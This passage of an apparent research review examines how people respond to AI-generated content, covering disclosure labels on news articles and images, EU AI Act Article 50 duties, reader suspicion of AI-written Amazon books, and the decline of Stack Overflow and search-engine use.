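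The more successful lessons generally give people a way to tell true content from false, whether a technique to look for, practice with both kinds or a pointer to good sources. The videos in *Echoes of Doubt* and the deepfake warning gave people a reason for suspicion but no way to direct it at the false items. Tulin and colleagues therefore recommend concrete guidance on recognising AI-generated content, where feasible, and directions to reliable sources.

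Teaching people to spot fake pictures may not be feasible for long. The German newspaper readers did barely better than chance at picking out AI images in early 2025, and the next generation of image tools may no longer produce the visible flaws that people are taught to look for. People who still rely on an outdated flaw may then accept a fake because it lacks that flaw. Advice about which sources check their pictures should stay useful for longer, since it does not depend on how good the fakes are.

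The right lesson also depends on how suspicious people already are. *Striking the balance between fake and real*, by Hameleers and van der Meer, examines when warnings can leave trust in accurate information intact. Tulin and colleagues cite it to support fitting lessons to the audience's level of distrust. The Canadians who watched no video already rejected about half of the true items, so they had more to gain from help recognising true news than from another warning about fakes.

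## Labelled and suspected AI content: news photographs and Amazon books

A general warning about fake content leaves people to guess which items are fake. Labels on individual articles and pictures should reduce some of that guessing, but most AI content has no label. People reading a news site or shopping for a book therefore often decide for themselves what looks AI-generated, and studies of a news photograph and of Amazon reviews show that they also suspect genuine work.

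### The disclosure penalty

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) measured the disclosure penalty, the drop in ratings when people learn that AI made something. A random sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a line stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

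The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six rating it one point lower. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. The label did not measurably change support for the policy or concern about online misinformation, whereas the picture quiz in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment had raised that concern. Labelling one article seems to make people doubt that article without making them more worried about other content.

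Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Wang and colleagues expected this to increase the penalty, but it reduced it from roughly 0.24 points to 0.08. When the survey took place in mid-2024, about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Some of the penalty may therefore have been a reaction to an unfamiliar technology, in which case it should be smaller now.

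*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no penalty. Participants read messages about four policy proposals. Each message was labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or left unlabelled. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on their judgments of accuracy, their attitudes to the policies or their willingness to share the message. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because neither label changed opinions about policy and an experiment could miss a penalty as small as 0.16 points.

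Even a real penalty isn't necessarily over-distrust, because AI-written articles may be wrong more often than others, and these experiments did not measure that.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested how much a notice about AI use should reveal. Participants read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. In the first session, nobody saw a notice. In the next two, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", while the other saw a paragraph that described the tool's tasks, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

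| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Paid a token to see an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles, and the drop in subscriptions was borderline significant (p = 0.059). Yet about two thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

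The analysis covered only 34 people. The session without a notice always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain part of the decline. The notices also differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only "an extra layer" of editing, while the paragraph-long notice listed structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. The short notice may have done little harm because it gave little detail.

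A news organisation's stated reason for using AI may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the stated reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. Even so, the images lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs.

### One article, four versions of its picture

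In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested how a single picture affects demand for a news outlet. In their preregistered experiment, 2,870 UK adults read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The article appeared with either the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit, or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label. Participants then chose whether to receive the outlet's weekly newsletter, and only then said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

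The last two rows of the table follow from the regression results.

| | Photograph, no credit | Photograph, credit | AI image, no label | AI image, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said the image was AI-generated | 47.2% | 42.9% | 45.8% | 51.6% |
| Asked for the newsletter | 36.5% | 39.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| Asked for it, among those who said AI | 31% | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Asked for it, among those who said real | 41% | 42% | 42% | 41% |

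Adena and colleagues randomly assigned people to the columns, so differences between columns in the first two rows show the effects of the pictures and labels. Demand for the newsletter barely changed, and the results rule out average effects larger than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points. People could not tell the images apart. Even with the label directly below the AI image, only about half said AI had made it.

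The bottom two rows group people by what they believed about the picture, not by an assigned condition. When there was no credit or label, people who thought the picture was AI-generated asked for the newsletter about 10 points less often than those who thought it was real. They also rated the outlet lower, for example giving it about 2.9 out of 5 for trustworthiness instead of 3.5. This gap was almost the same whether the picture was real or AI-generated.

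The only gap in Adena and colleagues' table is between readers who thought their picture was real and readers who thought it was AI-generated. Among those who thought it was real, demand was 41% for the real photograph and 42% for the AI image. They describe the pattern as a reversal, in which an AI image raises demand by about 10 points when readers don't notice it and lowers it by as much when they do. The reversal appears because they group people by whether they answered correctly. Those who answered wrongly either took the photograph for AI or took the AI image for a photograph, so the apparent advantage of unnoticed AI images comes from comparing suspicious readers with trusting ones.

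It is less clear whether suspicion caused the lower demand. Someone who already disliked the outlet might both decline the newsletter and suspect that its picture was AI-generated. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", and the answers split almost evenly, as they would if people were guessing, so many people may have guessed based on their general opinion of the outlet. Adjusting for age, politics and news habits hardly changed the gap, but those adjustments left out people's prior trust in The Conversation.

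Adena and colleagues tried to get round this by using the label, which they did assign at random, to estimate the effect of believing that the image was AI-generated. For the newsletter, they estimated a fall of 27 percentage points, but the margin of error was more than 70 points, too wide for the estimate to be useful. For perceived quality, they estimated a statistically significant fall of about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly twice the gap between suspicious and trusting readers. But the label's effect on belief was weak by the usual statistical standard, and the method assumes that the label affected opinions only through that belief.

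The lack of an average effect also doesn't rule out that believing an image is AI-generated reduces demand. The share of people who thought the AI image was AI-generated rose by about 6 points with the label. If that belief cut demand by 10 points, total demand would fall by only 0.6 points, far too little for this experiment to detect.

In one randomised comparison, people rated the outlet's quality lower when it labelled an AI image than when it credited a real photograph, by about 0.15 standard deviations in the regression results. Some may have thought the label applied to more than the image. One participant wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

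The experiment used one picture, one article and one reputable outlet, and the newsletter was free. Still, it suggests that a newspaper could lose the advantage *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had, because readers may mistake even its real photographs for fakes.

### What labels do to unlabelled content

When only some items carry a warning, people may assume the rest have passed a check, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The original finding concerned warnings about disputed content. An AI label is a weaker hint about whether a story is true, since AI images can illustrate true stories and real photographs can accompany lies.

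In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI labels have the same effect. They showed 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half of the claims were true, and the true and false sets each had six posts with AI images and six with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI image, and another saw a third of the posts mislabelled.

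People treated the labels as evidence about the claims. The regression results imply approximately these changes for a typical post, with the two groups that saw labels taken together:

| | Change in the share who judged the claim correctly |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 3 points higher |
| True claim, AI image | 5 points lower |
| False claim, human-made image | 3 points lower |
| True claim, human-made image | no detectable change |

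The labels therefore protected people from some false posts with AI images, but made them more likely to believe false posts with ordinary photographs. Overall, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (*d′* fell from 0.47 to 0.41), though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The labels moved people's suspicion to the wrong items as often as to the right ones, without the general rise in suspicion that warnings often cause.

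The design made this more likely. AI images accompanied true claims exactly as often as false ones, so relying on the labels could not help anyone judge whether a claim was true. It would help in a feed where most AI images illustrate false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough real posts that paired a true claim with an AI image, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. The shortage suggests that such posts were rare, at least on fact-checking sites.

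Altay and Gilardi found no spillover to unlabelled items in an experiment on news headlines. So AI labels can make unlabelled content look more credible, but the effect is small and may be specific to pictures. It should be most dangerous where labelling is patchy, because a forger can remove the label to make a post more credible. People in the group with mislabelling were indeed worse at rejecting false claims with AI images than people in the group with accurate labels.

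Labels could instead warn readers that a post may mislead them. *Unspectacular Feed* reports research in which labels about AI origin and labels about harm both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the harm labels discouraged sharing more. Harm labels are harder to apply because someone has to judge whether a post is misleading, whereas software can sometimes establish its origin.

### What Article 50 requires

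Disclosure is now partly a legal duty in the European Union. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Companies that provide generators of text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. (The article also covers systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data.)

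The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Its definition of a deepfake includes realistic pictures of places and events as well as people. Obvious satire, art and fiction need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work. Publishers must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

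These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one temporary exception. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, delayed the requirement for machine-readable marks until 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market before August. That deadline has now passed too. The amendment's longer delays, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk AI systems and not to Article 50, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

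Prajod and colleagues write that editorial work mostly falls outside the Act. That seems right for text that an editor has reviewed, but the exception doesn't cover pictures. A European news site that illustrated a report on real protests with a photorealistic AI image, as Adena and colleagues did, would probably have to label the image but could leave an AI-written, human-edited article unlabelled. Readers who assume that unlabelled work is human would then be wrong about the text. Others, like the participant in Adena and colleagues' study who took the picture's label to cover the whole article, could mistake human writing for AI writing.

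The machine-readable marks help readers only if a platform detects them and shows a label. They are also easy to lose. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that a screenshot is enough to remove the information that a common industry standard attaches to an image file.

Most novels fall outside the duty to disclose AI text, because they don't inform the public on matters of public interest. Since 2023, Amazon has required authors who use its self-publishing service to tell the company about AI-generated content. But it doesn't pass this information on to buyers, who have to work it out from the book.

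### Suspicion in Amazon reviews

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examines how often Amazon reviewers say they suspect a book is AI-generated. It uses 1,577 reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories, collected from Amazon's American site in February and March 2026. The analysis of suspicion uses only the 863 reviews with one to three stars, mostly those that other customers had voted most helpful.

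The language model GPT-5.2 scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently it expressed suspicion that AI had written the book. The model was instructed not to count books that are merely about AI. Dibia treated a score of 5 or more as suspicion. A second model gave the same score for 99% of the reviews it checked. Dibia also scored 50 reviews by hand without seeing GPT-5.2's answers, and disagreed with it about only one.

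By this measure, 38 of the 863 critical reviews, or 4.4%, expressed suspicion. Two of the 38 did not mention AI, including one from 2018 that suspected a human ghostwriter. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, where three titles accounted for all 13 cases. In the other categories, it ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening. These are shares of the most visible complaints, so they don't show what proportion of readers were suspicious.

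Dibia found that, of the 36 genuine accusations, 8 rested mainly on prose style, 7 on shallow content and 4 on poor writing, while 7 gave no evidence. Only 7 pointed mainly to visible traces of AI or to an author who seemed not to exist. One buyer of a gardening-themed colouring book "thought the little guy sitting on the tree stump was a carrot" because leaves were growing out of its head.

Such traces are fairly good evidence, especially when several reviewers report them independently. Style is much weaker evidence. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019 of being AI-written, before modern chatbots existed. Others cited bad grammar as a sign of AI, although Dibia notes that in another study, frequent users of language models cited *perfect* grammar.

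The subject of a book also affects whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% also suspected AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was about gardening, self-help or history. Readers of AI books may think of AI more readily as an explanation, but those books may also contain more AI text. Self-published books, which have no outside editor to keep AI text out, also attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers. Dibia could not separate these causes because no method reliably identified which books contained AI text.

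This uncertainty can hurt human authors. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people trusted human-written Airbnb profiles less when told that AI had written them, but only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. Amazon sells a similar mixture of books, so a careful author with a plain style can attract suspicion and has no easy way to prove that they wrote the book themselves.

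Suspicion of AI use hardly shows in the books' ratings. The book with the most accusations, a guide to making money with ChatGPT, had 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings, although reviewers suspected AI in half of its 18 sampled critical reviews. Accused books also ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, with a median position of 5.5 compared with 7. However, the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book whose sales had been ruined by suspicion.

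### Does the book trade fit the market for lemons?

The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market. His main example was used cars, whose sellers know which ones are bad ("lemons") while buyers do not. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to buyers and $8,000 to its owner, and a lemon is worth $4,000 to buyers and less to its owner. If a share *g* of the cars is good, buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average value,

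price = $4,000 + $6,000 × *g*.

At *g* = 75%, the price is $8,500 and everyone is willing to sell. If more lemons enter the market and *g* falls to 60%, the price falls to $7,600. Owners of good cars then keep them, buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price drops to $4,000. The good cars disappear as soon as their share falls below two thirds, although buyers would have paid enough to persuade the owners to sell if they had known which cars were good.

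The buyers in this theory adjust their offers to match the average quality of what is for sale. They are no more distrustful than they should be, yet the market still fails. For books, the theory predicts that buyers will struggle to recognise AI text, pay less for every book, and drive good authors out of the market.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this than the reviews do. The researchers ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon and matched the results to daily sales. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether they contained AI text. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles but only 12.1% of sales, and 10% of the top-selling 5% of titles.

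So buyers had some information about the books they chose. They can read a sample, check ratings or return to an author they like, unlike used-car buyers in Akerlof's model. But the gap in readership between books with and without AI text does not necessarily mean that buyers detect AI. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, attribute most of it to the kind of author who uses AI. The gap is also closing. By the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of sales in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, up from almost none in early 2023.

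The prediction about prices does worse. Novels with no AI text did earn less, with revenue per book in the first 90 days lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. That could mean that buyers had grown wary of all novels, but there is a simpler explanation, which is that many more books were competing for the same readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues favour this one and call it dilution. Their figures also show revenue growing 8.9-fold while the number of copies sold grew 7.3-fold, so the average price per copy *rose* by about a fifth. (The comparison starts from the sample's first quarter, when it contained few books, so the exact figure means little.)

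Crowding and distrust are hard to separate in sales data because both reduce what a good book earns. Human-written books earned more in only one genre, fantasy and horror, which was also the genre AI text reached latest and least. Either explanation fits this pattern. Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that these are associations, and genres differ in many other ways.

There is little sign so far that good authors are leaving. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were already active before language models spread have published more since then, while their output without AI has stayed stable. Average quality fell because weaker books entered the market, whereas in Akerlof's model it falls because good sellers leave. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of an earlier version of the same research, the 200th-best new book in a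 category each month has improved because there are so many more to choose from.

Individual authors may still quit. The Week's *When bots write books* describes Jess Michaels, a historical romance author with 117 novels, who is considering quitting after her sales fell steeply. But one author quitting would not by itself show that the book trade is a market for lemons.

From December 2022, one large marketplace for stock images let artists sell AI images if they labelled them, according to a talk abstract in Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). Human-made images became much scarcer there, and buyers preferred the AI ones, Stanford GSB reports. Buyers could see which images were AI-generated, so concealment can't explain why human artists withdrew. The artists seem to have lost out to a cheaper product that customers liked.

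The Amazon reviews fit Akerlof's starting point, in which buyers worry about something they can't verify, but they don't show the market collapse that follows. They contain no prices and no record of authors leaving, and the bestseller ranks don't show that suspicion reduces demand. Dibia concludes, more gloomily, that complaints can't correct anything if they don't affect a book's position. For a lemons problem to develop, buyers would have to care enough about AI authorship to stop buying, and many readers of cheap genre fiction may not mind it. The risk seems greater for a guide to edible plants, where a reader can't judge the content and an error could be dangerous.

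Akerlof also described how sellers of good products can escape the problem, for example with guarantees and brand names. A photo credit does something similar on a small scale. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, 43% of people took the real photograph for AI when it had a credit, compared with 47% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Anyone can add a credit to a fake, but YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice is harder to forge because it appears only when a cryptographically signed record in the file confirms where the video came from. People would still have to notice it. In Prajod and colleagues' study, 6 of the 40 participants missed or skipped at least one session's notices, even though the instructions told them to read the notice before each article.

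## Why people leave search engines and Stack Overflow

Amazon's bestselling books kept selling even when reviewers suspected that AI had written them. By contrast, users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, have almost stopped asking questions there, even though the site banned AI-generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release. Many people also say they use search engines less. Distrust might explain both declines, since forums and the open web now attract a lot of AI text. Convenience might also explain them, since ChatGPT gave people a quicker way to get answers.

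Each explanation makes its own predictions:

| | If people leave because of distrust | If people leave for convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Use falls after quality falls | Use falls after an easier alternative appears |
| Which questions disappear first | Hard ones, where a wrong answer is difficult to spot | Ones that AI assistants answer well |
| Stated reasons | Errors and junk | Speed and ease |
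| Where people go | To a source they trust more | To an easier source, whether or not they trust it more |

These tests can miss other motives. Someone may leave a forum because they find it unfriendly, even if they still believe its answers, and this is an important possibility for Stack Overflow.

### The ban on AI-generated answers

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, Stack Overflow (2022) announced a temporary ban on answers generated with it. The volunteer moderators explained that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The answers looked convincing and arrived in large numbers. In July 2026, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still prohibited all AI-generated posts, as well as using AI to reword one's own answer.

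The ban seems to have protected quality. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a programming forum on Reddit. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow were longer, more complex and more upvoted than those on the Reddit forum, though users can upvote wrong answers. Yet Stack Overflow received fewer questions and answers, and fewer newcomers contributed. If low-quality AI content had been driving people away, the ban should have slowed the decline.

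### How much of the fall ChatGPT caused

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each month fell by more than 99%, from 207,000 in March 2014 to 1,304 in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), which takes the counts from the site's public database. Huxiu blames the fall partly on AI and partly on strict moderation from 2014 onwards, when moderators and users closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions.

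A simple comparison of the periods before and after ChatGPT's release does not separate these causes. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports that answers fell by 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391, and questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%. Some of that decline would probably have happened without ChatGPT.

To separate the causes, researchers use difference-in-differences, the method that Campante and colleagues applied to newspaper visits. Here the comparison is with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less:

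effect = change in log posts on Stack Overflow − change in log posts on the comparison sites.

Logarithms turn the subtraction into a comparison of proportions. If posts fell by 20% on Stack Overflow and 5% elsewhere, Stack Overflow would have 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 84% of the posts otherwise expected, for an estimated effect of about a 16% fall.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found a similar result. They compared Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. They estimated that posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to those sites (an effect of −0.17, or 1 − *e*^−0.17 as a proportion). *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes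 a later version of the study, which put the fall at 25% within six months, with the largest drops in posts about the most widely used programming languages.

The true effect could be larger, because some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. It could also be smaller, because the ban came only five days after the release, so the estimate includes any posts that the ban itself discouraged. The estimate covers only the first months. The method would be hard to extend to 2026, since AI systems have become very good at mathematics and a site they haven't affected would be difficult to find.

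*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares Reddit communities where people ask for information with control communities over the six months after ChatGPT's release. Posts asking for information were about 5% higher relative to the controls, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. That rules out a loss like Stack Overflow's and, at least for informational questions, the 8.3% fall that Gao and Hahn found in Reddit's advice communities.

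So people did not leave every question-and-answer site just because an easier alternative existed. ChatGPT may have been better at code than at the things people ask on Reddit, or Reddit's users may want conversation as well as an answer. Many Stack Overflow users may also have wanted to leave for years but had nowhere better to go. In that case, the site's treatment of newcomers and ChatGPT's convenience both contributed to the decline, and their effects are hard to separate.

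The Reddit result also weakens the evidence about Stack Overflow's ban. *Unraveling the Impact* attributes the loss of posts to the ban by assuming that ChatGPT drew people away from Stack Overflow and Reddit's AskProgramming equally. If Reddit's programming forums were unaffected, like its other forums, then ChatGPT caused some of that loss. The study also uses evidence from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, so its conclusion does not depend on this assumption alone.

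### Easy questions went first

People seem to have taken their simple questions elsewhere before their hard ones. If they had left because they feared bad answers, the hard questions should have gone first, because a programmer can usually test a simple answer by running the code, whereas a subtle mistake in a complicated answer may go unnoticed for months.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about Python programming by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, basic questions made up 33.5% on average. Three years after its release, they made up about 6.7%, while the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex, which suggests that the change doesn't just reflect how the model judged difficulty.

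These are shares of a shrinking total. The study covers more than two million questions over five years, an average of at least 33,000 a month. If Python is typical, about 5,000 of those would have been advanced questions before ChatGPT, which is several times the number of questions of any kind that the site received in July 2026. Hard questions have mostly disappeared too, but later than easier ones. This is also consistent with people leaving for convenience, because AI systems learned to answer harder questions over the same period.

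The topics of the questions are a further clue to why people left. A language model should do best on topics that were common in its training data, and Han and colleagues found that topics that had been common on Stack Overflow lost share to rare ones. Across 30 programming languages, the shift was larger for the more widely used ones. Their conclusion that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely in common topics is less convincing. The decline in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points a week for common tags and by 0.11 for rare ones. Only the figure for common tags is statistically significant, but the two are similar, and the estimate for rare tags is bound to be noisy because they have so few questions.

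Strict moderation can explain a long decline better than a sudden change in who asks what. It could produce the same pattern, because moderators are more likely to close beginners' questions about popular languages, which are the most likely to duplicate old ones. But moderation had already been strict for eight years when the change occurred, and Han and colleagues found no similar shift between topics from 2019 to 2022.

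Distrust may still come later. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports that expert contributors have been leaving as well. If the people who write the best answers go, the site could get worse, which would give the remaining users a reason to trust it less.

### Using AI tools without trusting them

Stack Overflow has asked about AI in its annual survey of programmers since 2023. The table combines data from its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The 2024 figure for trust comes from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

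| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | not comparable |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | – | 43% | 33% | not comparable |
| View AI tools favourably | over 70% | 72% | 60% | 62% |

In 2025, 79% of programmers used AI tools but only 33% trusted their accuracy, so nearly half must have used the tools without saying they trusted them. Among all respondents, 46% actively distrusted the output, and many of them clearly used the tools anyway. People who leave a forum for these tools are not looking for a source they trust more. The survey didn't measure trust in Stack Overflow's own answers, which would have made the comparison better, but programmers probably trust those answers at least as much as AI tools, since most don't trust the tools.

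The fall in trust from 43% to 33% may be partly due to a change in the survey. According to Stack Overflow, the 2025 survey added a neutral option, and about 22% of respondents chose none of the four answers that expressed trust or distrust. Some of them might have chosen "somewhat trust" in 2024. Still, the share with an unfavourable view of AI tools rose from 6% to 20% over the same period.

The announcements have been more dramatic than the data. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) describes a "widening AI trust gap". A year later, the company reported that 87% of programmers had some trust in AI output, up from 31% (its own 2025 figures add up to 33%). Between the two surveys, it had replaced the question about accuracy with one about the circumstances in which people trust AI:

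| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes the first three rows and the 6.6% who trust AI with important decisions. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind. Trust may well have risen, since the tools have improved a lot, but these two surveys can't show that it has. The question about use changed too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents now tick the kinds of AI tool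 they use at work, instead of saying whether they use AI in their development process.

Our World in Data also points out that Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Programmers who have abandoned the site are therefore less likely to take part, and they may be the ones happiest with AI. As they drop out, average trust in AI among respondents could fall even if nobody's opinion changed. Stack Overflow also sells human-checked answers to AI companies, so it benefits from the idea that AI needs checking.

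With those limits, the reasons people give are consistent with leaving for convenience. In the 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visit Stack Overflow less often for simple questions (Stack Overflow, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). But 16% said they visit more, to check the sources of AI answers, which fits neither explanation for leaving. In a smaller survey reported in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 50% used it together with Stack Overflow. Lack of trust was the most common barrier to learning with AI, cited by 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users.

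Heavy use of a source that one doesn't much trust can still be calibrated reliance if checking is cheap, as it often is for programmers. (Not always. In 2025, 66% complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and those are the ones that a quick test can miss.)

Keeping junk out is worth most to people who can't easily recognise it, which may be why Stack Overflow didn't benefit from its standards as *Süddeutsche Zeitung* seems to have. The newspaper's readers needed someone to sort real pictures from fakes, whereas programmers could do much of the sorting themselves.

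Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. This is a fair point about the archive, which AI companies have used to train their models, but it is less reassuring about new problems, because when a programmer solves one in a private chat, nobody else can read or correct the answer.

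### Whether search results have got worse

Complaints that junk has overrun Google predate ChatGPT, but few researchers have followed the quality of results over time. The best-known study, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024), tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Many of the top results existed mainly to earn commission on sales, and higher-ranked pages tended to show signs of poorer writing. However, Google's results seemed to improve somewhat over the year, as the company changed its ranking system and spammers adapted. Product reviews attract unusually heavy spam, and a single year of data that began before most of the growth in AI text can't show much about search today.

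AI answers now appear above the ordinary search results. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries, so any change must have come from Google and the web rather than from users. In the United States, the share of searches that produced an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%.

Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones than the ordinary results did. The answers also varied less and linked less often to small websites. This could count as a decline in quality for someone who reads only the top of the page. But comparing two parts of the page doesn't show that the ordinary results have become worse, and a summary can cite a weak source and still be right.

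### Searching as much but clicking less

Visits from Google's unpaid search results fell by a third across more than 2,500 sites in the year to November 2025. People could have searched Google as often as before and stopped at the summary on the results page, so the drop doesn't show that they left.

A rough calculation shows how much the summaries might explain. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which people clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to a results page without an AI summary, and in 8% of visits to a page with one. If a share *s* of searches produces a summary, then

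clicks per 100 searches = 15 × (1 − *s*) + 8 × *s*.

If 42% of searches show an AI summary, the formula gives 12.1 clicks per 100 searches. If 67% do, it gives 10.3, so clicks fall by about 15% even if people search just as often. Aral and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that the median share of searches ending without a click was 80% with summaries and 60% without. With those figures, the same formula gives a fall of 16%.

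So the spread of summaries could account for a little under half of the lost referrals. This is only a rough estimate, because the test searches don't match what people really type, and Aral and colleagues stress that the difference in clicks is an association. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. In the seven countries that had AI answers in 2024, they appeared for 74% of questions in 2025 but only 15% of searches for a particular website. The rest of the loss could come from people clicking less on results pages without summaries, from changes in ranking, or from people searching less.

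### Moving from search to AI assistants

Some evidence suggests that people search less. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed people in nine countries for a 2026 report on generative AI. Those who use AI for information said they use both news and search engines less as a result, by a wider margin for search (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Among all respondents, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024.

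These are self-reports from AI users only, so they don't show how much the total number of searches has changed. AI is also far from fully replacing search. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 83% of respondents still searched online for answers, and 70% asked an AI.

Search lost more than news, as one would expect if people were choosing the easier tool. The factual questions people ask an assistant are often ones they would otherwise have typed into a search box. Using AI for news is much rarer, at 9% in the six countries the institute has surveyed since 2024. If distrust of fake content were the cause, news should have lost at least as much as search.

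Timing is weaker evidence of why people leave search engines than of why they left Stack Overflow, because an easier alternative and a possible cause of distrust arrived together. AI answers spread quickly between 2024 and 2025, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text on the web also began to grow faster in early 2025. Knowing which searches people moved to assistants first would help separate the two explanations, but there doesn't seem to be a study of this. People who moved for convenience should have started with factual questions and left searches for a particular website until last, whereas people who were tired of junk should have started with the searches that attract the most of it, such as those for product reviews.

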